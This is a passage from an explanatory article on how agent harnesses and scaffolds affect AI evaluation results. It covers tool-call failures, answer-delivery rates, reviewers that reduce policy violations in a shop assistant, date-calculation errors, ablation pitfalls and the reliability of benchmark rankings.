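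The records of each attempt help to explain the losses. When the tools were hidden behind a search function, Qwen found the right tool and then called it by name, but the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks, and tripled the number of tokens there without changing the score. The records also show that summarising took place in only 2% to 5% of attempts in the five commercial and open-source harnesses, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

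On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the model delivered an answer. For a given model, the share of attempts with an answer varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability therefore came from failures to deliver an answer, which a developer can sometimes fix with a small change. For example, Qwen's score on patient histories in ZeroClaw rose from 0.42 to 0.51 after the researchers turned on a reminder to submit the answer file.

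Huyut's experiment has the same structure, since three of his harnesses each make one change to the tool loop. Adding a reviewer cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals. Adding a long customer history raised the share to 11.1%. Making the model search for the rules raised it to 11.5%, though that increase could be chance. Violations were more common when the search missed the relevant section (17.1%) than when it found one (10.3%).

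None of the harnesses fixed the errors in counting days. On the 14-day withdrawal rule, the assistants were right in 67% of cases both with and without the reviewer, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes as the model it was checking. Huyut concludes that a harness can't fix a rule the model is unable to compute. But none of the five harnesses appears to have included a date calculator, which takes only a few lines of code, so the errors may be due to a missing component rather than a limit of the model.

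Removing one component at a time can also mislead when two components do the same job. Suppose the shop puts the refund rule in the prompt and also enforces it with a gate. If the shop removes only the rule from the prompt, the gate still stops every early refund, and if it removes only the gate, the model still follows the rule most of the time. Each component looks almost unnecessary, but removing both would let many violations through. Testing all four combinations reveals the overlap, and the formulas for models and scaffolds also work for two components. The number of combinations doubles with each new component, so a full test is practical only for a few components.

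### Choosing what to test

The right test depends on whether the company is choosing a model or a complete system. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) rated from 0 to 1 how well benchmark rankings would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation under similar conditions. Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored 0.15 to 0.84, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds.

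Adding more tasks does little to solve this. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

however many tasks it has. Here *σ*<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between models, *σ*<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup> the variance of the interaction and *n*<sub>a</sub> the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three. In the benchmarks they studied, infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

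Choosing the best scaffold for each model can be worthwhile, but the gain depends on how tasks are scored. Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven scaffolds and used some of the tasks to pick a scaffold for each model. On the remaining tasks, this raised the share completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one scaffold for all the models. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, barely changed. A company that needs replies to meet every constraint therefore has more reason to match the scaffold to the model than one that can accept partial compliance.

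The shop can make its decision without variance shares by running its current model and one alternative, each with and without the ledger, on the same set of conversations, and repeating the runs to measure the noise. From the four pass rates, it can work out how much the ledger adds to each model and how much the new model adds with or without the ledger. If either change achieves nearly all of the improvement, as in Jain's experiment, the shop can choose the cheaper one.
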